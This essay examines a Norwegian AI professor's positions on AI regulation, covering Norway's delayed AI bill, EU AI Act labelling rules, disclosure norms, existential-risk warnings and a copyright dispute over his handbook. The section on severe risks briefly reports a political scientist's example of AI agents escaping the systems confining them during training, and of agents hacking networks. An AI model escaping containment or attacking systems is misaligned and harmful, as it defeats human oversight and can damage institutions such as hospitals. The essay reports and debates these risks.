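Norway still has no AI law. The government sent a draft AI bill out for comment in the summer of 2025, but by August 2026 the government had fallen behind schedule, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). Digitalisation minister Karianne Tung planned another consultation in autumn 2026, on changes the EU had made to its AI Act, and hoped to put a bill before the Storting in spring 2027. The Storting then has to debate and pass it, so the law is unlikely to take effect before the second half of 2027.

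Tung acknowledged that even this timetable depends on negotiations with the EU about adaptations for the EEA countries. In June the Storting's newsletter on European affairs still called the date for adding the Act to the EEA Agreement unclear.

The EU caused part of the delay. Complying with the Act proved more burdensome than expected, according to an amending text from the Council of the EU, which aims to make compliance easier without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's main phase-in, originally due to end in August 2027, now runs until August 2028. Norway would have gained little by rushing to adopt a version that the EU was about to amend. But the EU's negotiators had agreed on a compromise text by 9 December 2023, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, so Norwegian officials have had three years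 to prepare for most of it.

The delay has some practical drawbacks. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules for chatbots have applied in the EU, and companies there also have to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Norwegian companies have to comply only for systems meant for use in the EU.

Tung argued that AI is still regulated in Norway, because data protection law, the penal code and the Copyright Act already apply to it. She is right, but those laws do not generally require a company to reveal that its customer service agent is a machine. Norway loses less by waiting on high-risk systems, such as programs that assess loan applicants, because the EU has also postponed many of the duties for them.

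### Goodwin and the Act

No public statement of Goodwin's views on the EU AI Act or the Norwegian AI bill has been found, though he may well have discussed them on his podcast.

Inga Strümke, an associate professor at NTNU in Trondheim and another well-known Norwegian explainer of AI, has been much clearer. In Norwegian SciTech News' *The danger of AI is that it’s so good* (2024), she argued that the European rules would protect consumers, and compared doing without them to letting everyone drive as fast as they wanted until something went horribly wrong. She wants the Act even though she does not expect killer robots to take over the world.

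### Rules for the user

Goodwin has mostly recommended that people who use AI be open about it. In the August 2026 article in Digi.no, he suggested that anyone who has had AI polish a text can simply say so. He was stricter about opinion pieces, arguing that if a language model writes one for you, it is no longer your opinion.

An informal rule like this works only if people have little reason to hide that they used AI. Goodwin likes the dash, but he has stopped using it because readers now take it as a sign of AI. If a professor of AI changes his punctuation to avoid suspicion, a student with a grade at stake will probably hesitate to disclose using AI. Shame, which Goodwin thinks is the wrong response to AI use, certainly makes disclosure harder.

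The EU's labelling rule overlaps with Goodwin's standard but has different limits. It does not apply to purely personal use, such as a wedding speech. It also exempts AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper could print an opinion piece by a language model without a label once an editor had checked it. Goodwin would presumably object to that piece, but his standard is one of good conduct, and he has not asked for a law to enforce it.

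Goodwin has openly questioned one Norwegian government restriction, the recommendation to take AI out of school, particularly primary school. He pointed out that ordinary tools such as Google's search engine and Microsoft Word now include AI, and asked where people should learn to use it if not at school. His colleague Elisabeth Asser was more positive about slowing down, but also wanted critical thinking in the curriculum.

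Goodwin makes a good point about ordinary tools, because teachers could hardly enforce a complete ban when the word processor contains AI. His question is less of a problem for the government, because a child who does not use ChatGPT at nine can still learn to use it at fourteen, and may by then be better at noticing its mistakes.

Goodwin and Asser disagree more sharply about whether anyone can use language models ethically. Asser's answer so far is no, according to Forskning.no's *Er det mulig å bruke KI på en etisk måte?* (2026), an article their university produced and paid for. She compares using ChatGPT or Claude to buying blood diamonds, an analogy she took from the American researcher Joy Buolamwini. Her reasons include the low-paid workers who sort violent and abusive material so that companies can train the models. The podcast episode behind the article also covers authors whose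 texts the companies used without asking.

Goodwin called the comparison "en voldsom påstand" (a drastic claim). Two weeks later he named copyright among the problems society has to solve, so he takes at least one of these complaints seriously.

An individual user can do little about either complaint except stop using the models, but a law can put duties on the companies. The EU AI Act does this to a limited extent for copyright, by requiring companies that develop general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the material they trained on. The Act does not regulate the pay or working conditions of the people who sort the data.

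### The argument over "superintelligence"

In September 2026 President Donald Trump renamed artificial intelligence "superintelligence" and ordered the whole US government to use the new term in official documents, complaining that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Goodwin told the Norwegian technology site kode24 that he was no fan of the change (Rognsvåg, *Ut mot Trumps KI-omdøping*, 25 September 2026).

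His main objection was that the name is wrong. He defines superintelligence as AI better than humans at everything humans can do, including making new AI. General AI would be as good as humans at everything. Goodwin said that we have neither, and that today's AI has narrow intelligence for particular tasks such as writing and recognising images.

He is right that current AI falls short of his definition of superintelligence, but "narrow" is an outdated description. A single language model can now write essays, interpret photographs, write code, and work through long tasks with little help. The leading models are somewhere between a program that only recognises images and one that beats people at everything.

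Goodwin disagrees with Trump over whether the intelligence in AI is super, but he is closer to him on the word "artificial", since both think the intelligence is not fake. In his handbook, Goodwin writes that the intelligence that arises in ChatGPT is just as real as the intelligence in him and his reader. Holme and Espeland call this claim so oversimplified that it borders on incorrect.

Goodwin also said the name could, at worst, lead people to try to solve the wrong problems with the technology. He wants them to solve the problems society is struggling with now or soon will be: biased models, copyright, lost jobs and "AI slop", the low-quality machine-made text and images that fill the internet. A superintelligent AI would bring quite different problems.

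The EU AI Act addresses some of the concerns on his list more fully than others. Its strictest rules on bias apply only to high-risk systems. Labels may help readers recognise slop, but the Act does not limit how much of it anyone can publish. The Act does least about jobs. An employer must inform staff before using a high-risk system at work, but can still replace them with AI under the Act. This comparison does not show whether Goodwin thinks the Act is good.

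### Can the severe risks wait?

Several people who build AI think the severe risks are urgent. Twelve days before the kode24 interview, *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga* (Kræmer and Rønning, 2026), an article from the public broadcaster NRK, reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him.

Jacob Coxon had just left his research job at Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

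Such a figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases. Tore Wig, a professor of political science at the University of Oslo, thinks human civilisation is unlikely to end soon, but he argued that a risk of this size still deserves action, just as someone who learned they had a 10 per cent chance of getting cancer in the next year ought to take it seriously. Wig wants the state to regulate AI because he does not expect companies in such an intense race to regulate themselves.

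In the same article, Goodwin supported much of what Wig said. This support is too general to show that he favors state regulation, but it does show that he doesn't dismiss the warnings. He has also made some fairly dark forecasts. In Science Norway's *Researchers predict 10 ways artificial intelligence will shape the coming years*, he and his colleague Per-Arne Andersen made ten predictions for the years to 2029, including a new arms race.

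Goodwin disagreed with Wig about how to describe AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Wig had compared the runaway development of AI to meeting a hostile civilisation, and said that the agents show signs of agency and organisation. Goodwin thought it a little exaggerated to give them almost human qualities. He said people built the agents to cooperate with each other and to try to hack, so they manage to hack when someone sets them to it. He added that they can now do a good deal more than before.

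This correction is useful for cases where researchers told a model to break into something. It is less useful for another of Wig's examples, in which agents got out of the systems confining them during training. If nobody had asked them to get out, people having built them to hack explains only how they were able to. A hospital that loses its computer systems to an AI agent is also harmed just as much, even though the agent has no human qualities.

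The disagreement about priorities is largely about timing. Goodwin told Rognsvåg that a superintelligent AI could quickly lead to more and even better AI, because it would be better than people at making it. If so, there would be very little time to write rules once it existed. Norway will have taken well over three years to adopt a law that the EU largely agreed on in December 2023. That is a strong reason to start early, even for someone who thinks superintelligence is far away. But politicians who write rules for machines nobody has seen may easily get them wrong.

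Severe harm also does not require superintelligence. An AI system could be very good at attacking computer networks and still be very bad at many things people do easily. Goodwin's 2024 warning about open data was about what hostile states and criminals could do with the AI that existed then.

Legislators can address both sets of problems. The EU wrote most of the Act for ordinary products and services, but the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. The code of practice for these developers covers the risk that people lose control of a model. These duties are much weaker than what Amodei asked for, because the Act has no mechanism for slowing the whole field down.

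### The dispute over his handbook

Goodwin's *Håndbok i kunstig intelligens* led to a more practical argument about rules in November 2026. Holme and Espeland, a librarian and a lecturer at the university college Høyskolen Kristiania, criticised it in Forskerforum, a magazine for Norwegian researchers. They liked the idea of such a handbook and called its list of tools solid, but they found that Goodwin wrote a lot about how people can use AI and little about whether they should.

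Their most serious charge concerns copyright. They cite several passages in which Goodwin suggests uploading research articles or whole books to commercial AI services. In one exercise, the reader finds relevant articles, uploads them to ChatGPT and asks it to propose research hypotheses. In another passage, he asks the reader to put five to ten articles into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents.

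Goodwin addresses the law in a paragraph on page 130, after several of these suggestions, and calls it a "legal challenge". He says there that he uploaded the handbook itself to ChatGPT, and that it could just as well have been any published textbook a student has as a PDF before an exam. His critics reply that this is a breach of Norwegian law, not a legal challenge.

They probably put this too broadly. Many research articles have open licences that let anyone copy them, and Norwegian copyright law allows people to make a few copies for private use. But publishers rarely release textbooks on open terms, and a researcher who uploads an article at work may not be making a private copy. Whether an upload is legal depends on the text, the purpose and probably the service. Goodwin's own book was about the safest example he could have picked. Students need to know before doing the exercises that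 uploading "any published textbook" is much riskier.

The critics make a stronger case on data protection. They report that the handbook's section on analysing datasets with AI does not mention data protection law. A researcher cannot simply give an outside company a survey containing personal details. Goodwin knows this problem well, having asked for anonymised research data in 2019.

They also object that he put the chapter on ethics and pitfalls last. Its discussion of how AI can distance students from their own learning begins on page 317 of 320.

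Goodwin replied in Forskerforum that showing what AI can do is not encouraging cheating. This is a reasonable defence of the exercise with the reflection text, where students describe what they have learned, because lecturers need to see how well ChatGPT writes such texts before they decide whether to keep grading them. It is a weaker defence of the uploads, because telling readers to upload articles goes beyond showing them what is possible.

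Forskerforum also reviewed the book, under a friendlier headline saying that Goodwin shows how language models can reduce the workload of busy students, teachers and researchers. That helps a lecturer with a lot of administrative work. Whether it helps students depends on the task, because a student who lets ChatGPT come up with the hypotheses has skipped some of the thinking the course was supposed to teach.

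The order of the book and Goodwin's remark about schools both suggest that he wants people to start using AI and learn about its limits along the way. But he wrote the handbook for users, and he could be relaxed about how students use ChatGPT and still want strict rules for the company that makes it. The dispute is also about laws that Norway already has. The Norwegian AI bill would mostly put duties on companies and public bodies, so a student who wants to upload a textbook in 2028 will still have to consult the Copyright Act.
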